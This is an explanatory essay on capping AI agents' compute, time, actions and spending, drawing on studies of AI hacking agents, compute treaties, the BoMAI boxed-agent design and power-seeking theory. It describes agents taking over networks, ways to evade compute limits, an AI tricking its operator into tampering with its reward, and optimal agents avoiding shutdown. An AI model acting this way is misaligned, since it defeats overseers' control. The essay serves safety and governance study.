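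These figures assume that the agent has no better method than guessing. Between 2006 and 2008, Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, contained a programming error that left only 32,768 possible keys of each type and length. An attacker who knew about the error could try them all on an ordinary computer. The agent might also use a few hundred tokens to email the file's owner, pretend to be the IT department and ask for the key.

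Even without such mistakes, the bound of 10<sup>11</sup> years depends on the assumption that no method is much faster than guessing, which nobody has proved. There is good evidence for it. AES, the most widely used cipher with 128-bit keys, has withstood more than twenty years of attempts to break it, and the best published attacks are only a few times faster than trying every key. For most harms the evidence is much weaker. Nobody has spent twenty years looking for the least compute a language model needs to break into an office network, so researchers can only measure what existing agents achieve with different amounts of compute.

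### What a few dollars buy

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared how much extra spending helps agents that attack computer systems with how much it helps agents that investigate attacks. The attack test was Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges in which the agent has to recover a hidden string of text. The defence test was BOTS v1, in which the agent searches a fictional company's security logs to answer 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection. Both tests used the same agent program with different tools, and each model attempted every task three times.

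In most runs, the software stopped any attempt that cost more than $2.10 and marked it as a failure. The agents did not know about this limit, so Kassianik and colleagues could also estimate the effect of a lower one. They replayed the records and counted every attempt that had cost more than $0.80 as a failure:

| Model | Attack: solved within $0.80 | Attack: solved in full run | Defence: points within $0.80 | Defence: points in full run |
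|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |

In the hacking challenges, extra money mostly let agents run more commands and gave them more chances to recover from a false start. DeepSeek v4 Flash used its tools about 145 times per challenge, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5, and was still solving new challenges after 800 uses. In the investigations, an agent that had overlooked the relevant part of the logs often spent the extra money on searches that did not help. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest and used its tools 603 times in total, while DeepSeek v4 Flash used them 4,450 times and scored 21 points lower. Doubling DeepSeek's spending limit to $4.20 raised its score by less than one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance.

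A tight budget would hinder attackers more than defenders if this pattern were general, but GPT-5.5 gained more from extra money in defence than in attack. In the test with the $4.20 limit, 14 of DeepSeek's 93 attempts reached a separate limit of 250 messages, so DeepSeek may not have been able to use all the money. BOTS v1 has been public since 2017, and GPT-5.5 scored 54.9% from the questions alone, without looking at any logs, so it may have remembered some answers and needed no budget to find them.

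The results suggest that a spending limit is a poor way to prevent attacks. GPT-5.5 solved hacking challenges at an average cost of $1.16 each, and a limit of $0.80 would have prevented very few of its successes. A limit low enough to prevent most of them would also rule out much ordinary work. A model's training can matter far more than its budget. For example, Claude Fable 5 refused the challenges in all 117 attempts and scored zero.

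### Taking over a network

Longer attacks need more compute. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three.

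AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the takeover of the simulated network with a budget below 30 million tokens. A cap of 20 million would therefore have prevented every complete takeover in these tests, though not the earlier steps, some of which could do harm by themselves. These results describe existing models and don't set a lower limit on the tokens the attack requires, since newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens than their predecessors. The network was also an easy target, because the agent started with access to it, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences.

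The number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises with the time a skilled person would take, both on AISI's shorter hacking tasks and on software tasks from the research organisation METR. A task that takes a person a minute uses thousands of tokens, an hour's work uses millions, and a week's work uses billions. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models have an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take an expert about two hours. With 50 million, they have the same chance on tasks of about 14 hours, although the longest task in the set takes only 12. The purchasing assistant's quota of two million tokens, though modest for reading catalogues, is not far below the smaller of these amounts and would be enough for a good deal of hacking if the assistant had the right tools.

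These figures also suggest that a cap reduces a model's ability by a smaller percentage than it reduces the budget. Cutting the budget by 95%, from 50 million tokens to 2.5 million, makes the longest tasks that a model can reliably complete about 86% shorter.

### Looking for a plateau

AISI found no point at which extra tokens stopped helping the strongest models it tested on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that a larger budget would have taken it further. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model levelled off within its usual budget. When performance levels off, an operator can find the most an agent can do by testing it with a large enough budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing an attack, and helps little when it gets no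 useful feedback.

MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance levels off after a certain number of tokens for models from every release period it examined. But that number grew over time, so the newest models may not level off until after 100 million tokens. The test itself can also cause a plateau. GPT-5.5 gained little from extra money on Cybench partly because it had already solved more than 90% of the challenges.

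Tests with small budgets can make a model look safer than it is. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model may fail a task only because it ran out of tokens, and that this problem may get worse as models improve. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, produced with the security company Irregular, recommends large budgets for the same reason. An operator who enforces a cap of two million tokens can reasonably test the agent with two million. If the operator later raises the cap to 50 million, the earlier test gives little assurance that the agent is safe at the new cap.

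The cap also has to apply to the total compute used across all attempts. If an agent with 100 million tokens has a 30% chance of taking over a network, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A limit of 100 million tokens per run would allow all ten, though the owner of a real network might notice one of the earlier attempts.

### Why people can count compute

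A limit on one company's agents does not bind anyone else, so some proposals would limit how much compute anyone in the world may use to train or run an AI system. They usually measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication, and speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that hardware is much easier to control than software. Anyone can copy a program, change it or send it abroad at almost no cost. The chips for advanced AI are expensive and very hard to make, and inspectors can count them. Few companies can produce them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines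 that print them, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten draw partly on *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024), which made the case earlier.

Chips could also enforce some limits themselves. Aguirre describes chips that connect only to other approved chips, which would limit the size of a cluster. Others would run for a licensed number of operations and then stop until they received new permission. These limits are stronger than written rules, but they work only if nobody finds a way around them.

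### Aguirre's limits and how he counts

Aguirre proposes a hard limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP on the total compute that goes into any output of an AI system, and another of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s on its speed. A system running at the maximum speed would reach the total compute limit in 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 116 days.

The total depends on what one counts. The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* include every earlier computation that could have changed a given output. For a model trained only on material written by people, the total is the compute used to train it and to produce the output. If a developer trains a large model with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and then uses its answers to train a smaller one with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the smaller model counts as 5.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, because its abilities depend on both rounds of training. Without this rule, a developer could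 split a forbidden training run into several permitted ones.

The same method should limit agents that run for a long time. An agent that keeps reading its own notes carries all its earlier computation into each new output, so its total keeps rising. However, the count stops wherever a person has significantly changed the input. The appendixes do not define how large the change has to be, and a company that wanted to reset its total would have good reason to employ people to edit an agent's notes.

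The treatment of failed experiments leaves another gap. If a developer trains several models and discards all but one, only the compute for that one counts. A developer could therefore train a thousand models with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP each, keep the best, and report 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP instead of 10<sup>29</sup>. This would not produce the same result as a single training run of 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, but the developer would still benefit from compute that doesn't count toward the limit.

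Aguirre calls total compute a "very imperfect" proxy for capability and risk but defends it because people can measure and verify it. He thinks his compute limits are unlikely to prevent an AGI powerful enough to cause serious disruption. They are mainly meant to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, so he also proposes strict legal liability and licensing for systems that are highly capable, autonomous and general.

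### A lower limit

A draft treaty from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets its limit a thousand times lower. It would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for any above 10<sup>22</sup>. Many existing models already exceed the upper limit, including DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. Since nobody can recall models that anyone can download, the treaty would instead prohibit using more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train existing models further.

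The treaty would also require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s to keep the chips in a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. On realistic assumptions, 16 H100s can perform 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week and 10<sup>24</sup> in two years. This cap on training speed works only because two years is a long time to wait. Several owners could train faster by pooling their chips, so the treaty would forbid them to connect their chips for training.

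The thousandfold gap between the two proposals comes from uncertainty about how much compute is dangerous. Scher and colleagues say that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, whereas physicists can calculate a critical mass for uranium. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but they use compute because they can measure it. Because of the uncertainty, they choose a low limit and accept that it will also prevent the training of some harmless models.

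A limit on training does little to prevent harm from existing models. The models that took over AISI's simulated network would remain just as capable if all training stopped tomorrow. Scher and colleagues say that once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them.

Developers can also compensate for less training by letting a model work for longer. MIRI estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much compute when it runs to make up for the reduction. The increase is larger for long and difficult tasks, where larger models make better use of each token. A limit on training compute therefore still reduces what a model can achieve with a given amount of compute when it runs, but someone with enough chips could make up some of the difference.

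### Electricity

Chips need power, which gives governments another way to find and stop them. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW day and night. Utilities can look for such loads in their records, and inspectors can cut the supply to a whole building from one place. Koopmanschap and Barten treat cutting the power as the last resort when inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing.

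Smaller sites are much harder to find. One automated classifier of satellite images identified every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Large data centres need distinctive cooling towers, whereas a site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 H100s fits into a 12-metre container and draws about 100 kW, and millions of ordinary commercial customers each draw a similar amount. Sixteen H100s need about 16 kW, roughly as much as two home electric-car chargers.

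Hidden sites are a serious problem for a low limit. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in little more than a day, but would need more than three years to reach Aguirre's 10<sup>27</sup>. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million AI chips have no known owner, and they think a deliberate attempt to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might succeed.

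A limit on electricity also permits more computation as chips improve. Physics sets an upper bound, because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses this minimum to estimate that ordinary chips could eventually perform about three million times as many operations per joule as today's. Computers that avoid erasing information might exceed that. A cap of 10 MW therefore does limit computation, but the limit is millions of times too high to be useful.

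### Better algorithms

Better training methods let a developer produce an equally capable model with less compute. *Effective compute* takes this into account by measuring how much compute the older methods would have needed. If efficiency improves by a factor of *a* each year, a fixed limit of *C* permits

*C* × *a*<sup>*t*</sup>

of effective compute after *t* years. It permits ten times the original amount after 1/log<sub>10</sub>(*a*) years:

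| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until a fixed limit permits ten times as much | Limit after three years that matches 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 2.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 4.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> |

Scher and colleagues use the rate of three times a year, which they take from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study of models from 2012 to 2023. The estimate's 95% confidence interval is equivalent to about 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, so a rate of six lies just above it. The rows for 16 and 60 show what would happen if progress were much faster than it was in that period.

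Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2 on its own, or about two years' progress at the usual rate. A regulator who lowered the limit by a factor of three every year would have had too high a limit after such an invention.

Better algorithms raise the leverage *L* of each unit of compute, so the bound *L* × *R* rises even if everyone obeys the cap on *R*. The encryption key is free of this problem only as long as nobody finds a better attack on the cipher.

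### How far efficiency could go

Forethought, a research organisation, estimates that better software could eventually increase effective compute by a factor of about 10<sup>12</sup>. It starts by comparing AI training with human learning. A person's brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> operations while learning over a lifetime, and Forethought assumes that training a future GPT-6 would take 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. If each FLOP is as useful as one brain operation, software could improve by a factor of at least 10<sup>5</sup> before AI learned as efficiently as a person.

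People are probably not the limit either. They spend little of their lives in focused study, and their brains had to fit inside a skull. Forethought estimates that better data and algorithms could add a further factor of 10<sup>4</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup>, for a total of 10<sup>9</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup>. It uses the middle of that total range.

If software improved by a factor of 10<sup>12</sup>, a model equivalent to this GPT-6 would take 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP to train, which one H100 could do in less than two minutes. At the low end of the range, one H100 would need a little over a day. No limit on compute could prevent such training without also prohibiting ordinary computers.

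The estimate is very rough, and Forethought presents it as a preliminary note in which it has limited confidence. Comparing an operation in a brain with one in a chip is largely guesswork, and progress could slow long before it reached any physical limit. If efficiency tripled every year, it would take about 25 years to improve by a factor of 10<sup>12</sup>. The estimate gives little reason to expect efficiency gains to run out before they undermine a limit on compute, though it does not show that such a limit would fail soon.

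### Lowering the limit

Supporters of these limits reply that governments can lower them as algorithms improve. In Aguirre's example of an international scheme, an agency could lower the limit to compensate for better methods, or raise it if somebody proved that larger systems were safe. In the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues, the head of a technical body could change the limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless a council, initially made up of the United States and China, approved it. Either country could therefore keep an outdated limit in place by refusing to agree.

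A lower limit is also harder to enforce. If a dangerous training run needs 100,000 H100s today and efficiency improves threefold every year, the same run will need 10,000 after about two years, which is near the smallest number that can be reliably detected, and 100 after a little over six. Faster chips would shorten these times. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to be able to watch known chips and track new ones for some time, but finding hidden sites gets much harder as the limit falls. They add that new training methods may work across scattered computers with slow connections, including ordinary consumer machines.

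The treaty's limit of 16 H100s would have to fall as algorithms become more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, the equivalent limit after three years would be less than one H100. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and consider it wrong to try. They therefore propose to slow the efficiency gains by restricting research into more capable general AI, with exceptions for applications such as self-driving cars. They call this controversial and "normally a bad idea", but argue that limiting compute alone would let AI keep improving through better algorithms.

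They think such restrictions are practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only methods on an agreed list. But a small group could develop an unapproved method in private, without a warehouse or power supply. Governments would have to rely on intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers to find out about it.

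## Time, actions and money

An operator can also limit how long an agent runs, how many actions it takes and how much it spends. The purchasing assistant already has a one-hour session and a $500 card, and its operator could also set it to stop after 200 actions.

A time limit does not bound harm by itself. Suppose the agent can do at most *h* dollars of harm per second while it runs, and whatever it leaves behind can do at most *A* dollars of harm afterwards. For a session of *T* seconds,

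total harm ≤ *h* × *T* + *A*.

The session limit fixes only *T*. If the assistant can place one order a second, each costing the office up to $50, an hour-long session allows up to $180,000 of harm even when *A* is zero. Cutting the session to a minute reduces this to $3,000 but leaves *A* unchanged.

### What continues after the agent stops

In its last second, the assistant could set up a weekly order, schedule a program to run at midnight, or email a colleague to say that a supplier has changed its bank details. The operator can find and cancel the weekly order and the scheduled program, or prevent the assistant from creating them. The email is harder to deal with because the colleague may act on it days later, using their own authority and a card that the assistant's limit doesn't cover.

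An agent may also continue beyond a single session. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes agents that keep memories between tasks, start further processes and save their state so that somebody can launch them again. An operator who wants to limit *T* for an agent that reads its own notes has to add up all its sessions, as with Aguirre's count of compute. If the operator revokes a permission, Zhang's software, which sits between agents and the computer, prevents the agent from regaining it by returning to an earlier saved state. The software cannot undo some effects outside the system, such as an email that somebody has already read.

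### How far ahead an agent cares

Limiting how long an agent acts is different from limiting how far ahead its goal extends. An assistant that runs for an hour but has the goal of minimising the office's costs over the whole year has a reason to arrange things that outlast its session. If its goal covered only the current hour, it would have no such reason, even if it ran all year, but it would also have no reason to avoid damage that appears later. AI researchers call an agent with such a short-term goal *myopic*.

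Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combine myopia with isolation in a design called BoMAI, short for boxed myopic artificial intelligence. They start from a problem with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose actions that earn a high score, or reward. A sufficiently capable agent could earn the most by seizing control of whatever supplies the reward and then stopping people from taking it back. BoMAI works in *episodes* that remove this incentive:

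1. A human operator enters a sealed room that contains the computer, and the door locks.
2. BoMAI prints text on a screen. The operator types replies and gives each of BoMAI's messages a reward between 0 and 1.
3. The episode ends after a fixed number of messages or when a time limit expires. If the operator presses the button to leave early, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets zero for the remaining messages.
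4. BoMAI chooses its messages only to maximise its reward for the current episode.

BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave until the episode is over. By then BoMAI has received all the reward it is designed to maximize, so power in the outside world cannot increase that reward.

The design needs both the room and the short time horizon. An agent that cared only about the next hour could still try to seize control of its reward within that hour if it had an internet connection. If the agent were confined to the room but cared about later episodes, it could persuade the operator to do something outside that would raise its reward next week.

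### What the proof about BoMAI establishes

BoMAI has to learn how the world works, and it could learn something false. Cohen and colleagues are particularly concerned that it could misunderstand its reward, which the computer stores in memory. BoMAI might believe that its reward is whatever the memory cell eventually contains, even if somebody changes the cell after the episode. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits all of BoMAI's experience as well as the truth does. But it would give BoMAI a reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside that eventually changes the cell.

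To discourage such beliefs, Cohen and colleagues penalise models of the world that need a lot of memory. BoMAI considers many possible models, each of them a program, and gives each one an initial weight proportional to

*β*<sup>*ℓ*</sup>,

where *ℓ* is the memory the program may use to work out what happens during an episode and *β* is a number between 0 and 1. If *β* is 0.5, each extra memory cell halves the weight. Programs can update their picture of the outside world between episodes without this penalty. A model that treats the outside world as frozen during an episode should therefore need less memory than one that has to follow outside events to predict the reward.

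The theorem concerns "benign" models, in which the reward for an episode doesn't depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode caused. As *β* approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. This requires several assumptions:

- The true world is among the models BoMAI considers. BoMAI would therefore have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives, which makes the algorithm hopelessly impractical.
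- Any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than a perfectly accurate model. The evidence for this is indirect. Among the better programs on a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning, memory use rose with the size of the environment.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer, and no information leaves the room during an episode.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who chooses its actions in some episodes. But neither theorem gives the number of episodes required. A later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), offers only informal arguments about the period before BoMAI becomes unambitious. The proof therefore does not bound the harm BoMAI could do in any particular episode.

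Even an unambitious BoMAI could give harmful answers. It earns its reward by convincing the operator, so a convincing wrong answer earns as much as a correct one. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this dangerous, because people can discover the mistake and try again, which they could not do if the agent had taken over the world. That is reasonable for a research proposal, but if the answer is a bridge design, people may discover the mistake when the bridge collapses. BoMAI has no incentive to prevent this, because its reward does not depend on anything that happens after the door opens.

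### Counting actions

Most agents are useful because they act outside a sealed room, so operators also need to limit what agents do outside it. As with the assistant's emails, limiting the number of actions limits the total harm only if there is also a limit on the harm each action can do, including through its later effects.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed reports, from 21 open-source projects, of agents that overran their budgets. In the most expensive case, a user lost about $2,150. Khan looked for projects with such problems, so the collection doesn't show how common overruns are, but it does show that some operators limit the number of steps when they want to limit spending. In a test with a budget of about half a cent, step limits let one model spend almost 14 times the budget. One report described a single call to a language model that used up to two million tokens,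 as many as the purchasing assistant's whole quota.

The count also depends on where the operator takes it, because one instruction can cause many actions further down the line.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares by mistake and lost more than $460 million. The orders came from a conventional program, not an AI agent. The trading lasted about 45 minutes, so a one-hour session limit would not have prevented any of the loss.

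*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (US Securities and Exchange Commission, 2013) describes a Knight program that split each customer's order into smaller ones. One of its functions, Power Peg, originally counted the shares traded for each customer and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

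In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers but missed the last one. On that server, the setting that was supposed to start the new function started Power Peg instead. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders after customers had received all their shares. It turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders to the exchanges, resulting in 4 million trades. A limit on the number of customer orders would not have helped, since 212 was an ordinary number.

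The unexplained trades accumulated in a Knight account with a $2 million position limit, but nothing connected this limit to the program that placed the orders. Knight's main monitoring tool recorded positions only after the trades had happened. It sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the position growing while the program continued to trade.

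By the time it stopped, Knight had net holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of 74 others that it did not own. Together, these positions were more than 3,000 times the $2 million limit. At the average rate, Knight would have passed the limit in less than a second. Even with an automatic check once a minute, it would have added nearly $150 million between checks.

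The eventual loss was about 7% of the positions. At that rate, a $2 million position would have lost about $140,000, so connecting the limit would probably have prevented almost all of the damage. It would not have strictly capped the loss, because someone who sells shares they don't own must buy them later, and the price can rise indefinitely.

Knight's losses continued after the orders stopped, because it still had to get rid of the shares. Those positions are part of *A* in the inequality for time limits.

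Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty program. Its staff tried to repair the program while it was trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those servers too. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

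### A counter that only rises

A spending cap has to stop a payment before it leaves. The main example used by Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, is an assistant that can send emails and transfer money. One of its rules is that no recipient may get more than a fixed amount per day. To enforce this, a separate program keeps a counter for each recipient on each day. When the assistant asks to transfer an amount *v*, the program checks whether

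*spent* + *v* ≤ *cap*.

If so, it allows the transfer and adds *v* to the counter. Otherwise it blocks the transfer. With a cap of $50 and $35 already spent, it allows a transfer of $15 but not one of $16.

The program enforces the cap exactly, whatever the assistant is trying to do. No series of requests can exceed the cap, and the program never interferes with a series that stays within it. Ray proves that exact enforcement is possible only for rules that an agent breaks at a definite moment that the program can recognise from the record so far. Such a program cannot enforce the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. When it has to allow or block the payment, the record doesn't yet show whether the confirmation will come, and the program can't take the payment back afterwards.

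The guarantee depends on reliable amounts and dates. If the assistant could report a $500 transfer as $5, or choose the date itself, it could spend more than the cap while the counter stayed below it. Ray therefore assumes a trusted clock. The counter must also never fall, so amounts can't be negative. If the operator subtracted income from the total, an agent that earned more than it spent would never reach the cap. Each day has its own counter, so none has to be reset at midnight.

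Rules that depend on meaning are much harder to enforce. Another of Ray's rules forbids the assistant to email personal data to anyone who isn't on an approved list, and counting can't detect personal data. In a test of 949 runs in which attackers tried to misdirect an agent, successful attacks fell from 45 to 4 when a small language model judged each action. But the model also blocked 78% of the agent's actions, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%.

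### Separate and total caps

A cap of $50 a day for each recipient allows the assistant to send $2,000 a day to 40 recipients. If it can add recipients freely, there is no upper limit at all, and a single fraudster may have several accounts. To limit the total, the operator needs another counter that covers every recipient, and the program has to check both counters before each transfer. A daily total is still a rate cap, so a lasting limit requires a third counter that never starts afresh:

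| Caps in force | Most that 40 recipients can get in a day | Most they can get in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| $50 per recipient per day | $2,000 | $60,000 |
| The same, plus $500 per day in total | $500 | $15,000 |
| The same, plus $2,000 in total for all time | $500 | $2,000 |

Daily caps also allow twice the daily amount within a few minutes, if the agent spends half just before midnight and half just after.

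Separate caps are still useful alongside a total. With only the $500 daily total, the assistant could send all $500 to one fraudster. The separate cap limits that fraudster to $50 per account.

### When the price is not known in advance

A transfer has a known amount, but the cost of a call to a language model depends on how long the answer turns out to be. A program that checks the budget only after each call can therefore let through one call that exceeds it. Khan's software avoids this by reserving money first:

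1. It estimates the most the call could cost, from the length of the request and the maximum length of the answer.
2. If the remaining budget can't cover this amount, it refuses the call.
3. Otherwise, it deducts the full amount and makes the call.
4. When the provider reports the actual usage, it returns the difference to the budget.

The cap then holds as long as the estimate is never too low, the provider respects the maximum length and reports usage truthfully, and prices don't change during the session. The condition on maximum length fails for reasoning models, which write hidden reasoning before they answer. Providers charge for this text, but the maximum length doesn't limit it. For these models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's controls over how much the model reasons.

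Cautious estimates also leave money unused. Khan's standard method reserves about four to six times the actual cost. Suppose an agent has a budget of $1 and makes 10-cent calls, but the software reserves 50 cents for each. After six calls the agent has 40 cents left, and the software refuses the seventh although the agent could afford four more. Asking the provider to count the tokens in advance makes the estimate nearly exact but adds a second or more to each call.

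In one of Khan's tests, five other ways of limiting an agent let it exceed a two-cent budget in all 30 runs, while the software that reserved money before spending it never did. A four-line counter that used the same estimates did equally well with a single agent, but it may fail when several agents share a budget.

### Simultaneous requests

Suppose ten helpers share a budget of $10, and each wants to make a call that costs $8. If all ten check the budget before any of them has paid, each finds $10 available, and together they spend $80. Each check is accurate when it is made. The helpers overspend because checking the budget and deducting the money are separate steps, so others can check in between.

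The software therefore has to do both in one step that no other request can interrupt. The first helper then reserves $8, and the other nine find only $2 left and have to wait or give up. When Khan let helpers share a counter without this protection, they exceeded the budget in all 30 runs. They never exceeded it with any of three methods that reserved the money properly. With Khan's own software, a program in which two helpers could spend the same money will not compile, so the programmer doesn't have to remember the precaution.

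Knight had made a similar mistake. Some of its trading groups had position limits, but these did not count orders that the exchanges had not yet filled. A group within its limit could therefore exceed it once the exchanges filled its outstanding orders.

A reservation also matters if the software crashes just after sending a payment, because the operator may not know whether the payment went through. Zhang's system records each such action before carrying it out. After a crash, it marks the result as unknown and does not automatically repeat the action. The operator should keep the money reserved until somebody has checked, because releasing it too early could let the agent spend the same $50 twice.

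## When the agent obtains more resources

The proof in "Bounded Harm" assumes non-creation, which fails if an agent can earn money, borrow it or use somebody else's computer. The operator may still get a bound from a weaker assumption, that there is a limit on how much the agent obtains for each unit it spends.

### The growth factor

Suppose an agent obtains at most *g* units of new resource for each unit it spends. This number is its *growth factor*. The agent spends its initial budget *R*, which brings in *g* × *R*, then spends that, and so on. Let *S* be the total it ever spends. Every unit of *S* comes either from the initial budget or from earlier spending, so if *g* is below 1,

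*S* = *R* + *g* × *S*, and therefore *S* = *R*/(1 − *g*).

For an initial budget of 100 units, this gives:

| Growth factor | Most the agent can spend in total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 |
| 1 or more | No limit from the initial budget |

The leverage bound becomes *L* × *R*/(1 − *g*), which is still a bound but is very sensitive to *g* near 1. An operator who estimates *g* at 0.9 when it is actually 0.99 underestimates the total by a factor of ten.

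A growth factor of 1 is like the point at which each split nucleus causes one further split. From there on, only outside supply or somebody's intervention limits the total. A time limit is one such intervention. If *g* is above 1 and the agent has time for *n* rounds of spending, the total is at most

*R* × (*g*<sup>*n*</sup> − 1)/(*g* − 1).

If an agent starts with 100 units and its resources grow by a factor of 1.06 each round, it can use a total of about 1,300 units over ten rounds and about 560,000 over a hundred. A one-hour session is therefore a strong limit if each round takes a day, but a weak one if each takes a second.

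A bound on worst-case harm must set *g* to the highest return the agent could get, because an average return gives only an average total. A lottery that pays back 50 cents per dollar has an average growth factor of 0.5, but an agent that spends $100 on tickets could win $1 million.

The growth factor also has to cover complete loops, in which the agent converts one resource into another and back. If the agent spends a dollar on tokens and uses them to earn 90 cents, *g* is 0.9 for money, although neither step on its own turns money into money.

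### Why an agent might want more

The worst case depends on whether an agent can obtain more resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to try. A robot that cares only about chess would play better with more computing power or with money to buy books and hire tutors, so breaking into computers or robbing banks could help it. Omohundro expected such tendencies in any goal-seeking system unless its designers explicitly counteracted them.

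Capping an agent's resources doesn't remove its incentive to get more, and may strengthen it. An assistant that runs out of tokens halfway through a task has more use for another million tokens than one with plenty left.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a related result for Markov decision processes. These are models with a finite number of states, in which the agent's action and perhaps chance determine the next state. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns the most reward over time. The *power* of a state is roughly the reward per step that an optimal agent could earn from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

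Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state gets 1/2 per step on average. If it can choose between two states to stay in, it takes the better one and gets 2/3 on average. With ten to choose from, it gets 10/11. More options therefore give the agent more power, whatever it turns out to want.

The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose going left leads to one state where the agent can stay, and going right leads to two. For any reward function that makes left the better choice, swapping the left state's reward with one of the right states' rewards makes right better. So going right is optimal for at least as many arrangements of the rewards as going left. In general, the proof requires the options on one side to contain a copy of the options on the other.

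The same reasoning applies to being switched off, which puts the agent in a state it cannot leave. If an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and could end up in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off, then shutdown is the best state for only a tenth of random reward functions. Optimal agents of this kind therefore tend to avoid shutdown.

### How far the theorem reaches

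Turner and colleagues' theorem covers optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments with the right symmetries. They conjecture, but do not prove, that such policies accumulate resources when agents value distant rewards nearly as much as immediate ones. They also describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions, and they acknowledge that designers do not pick reward functions at random.

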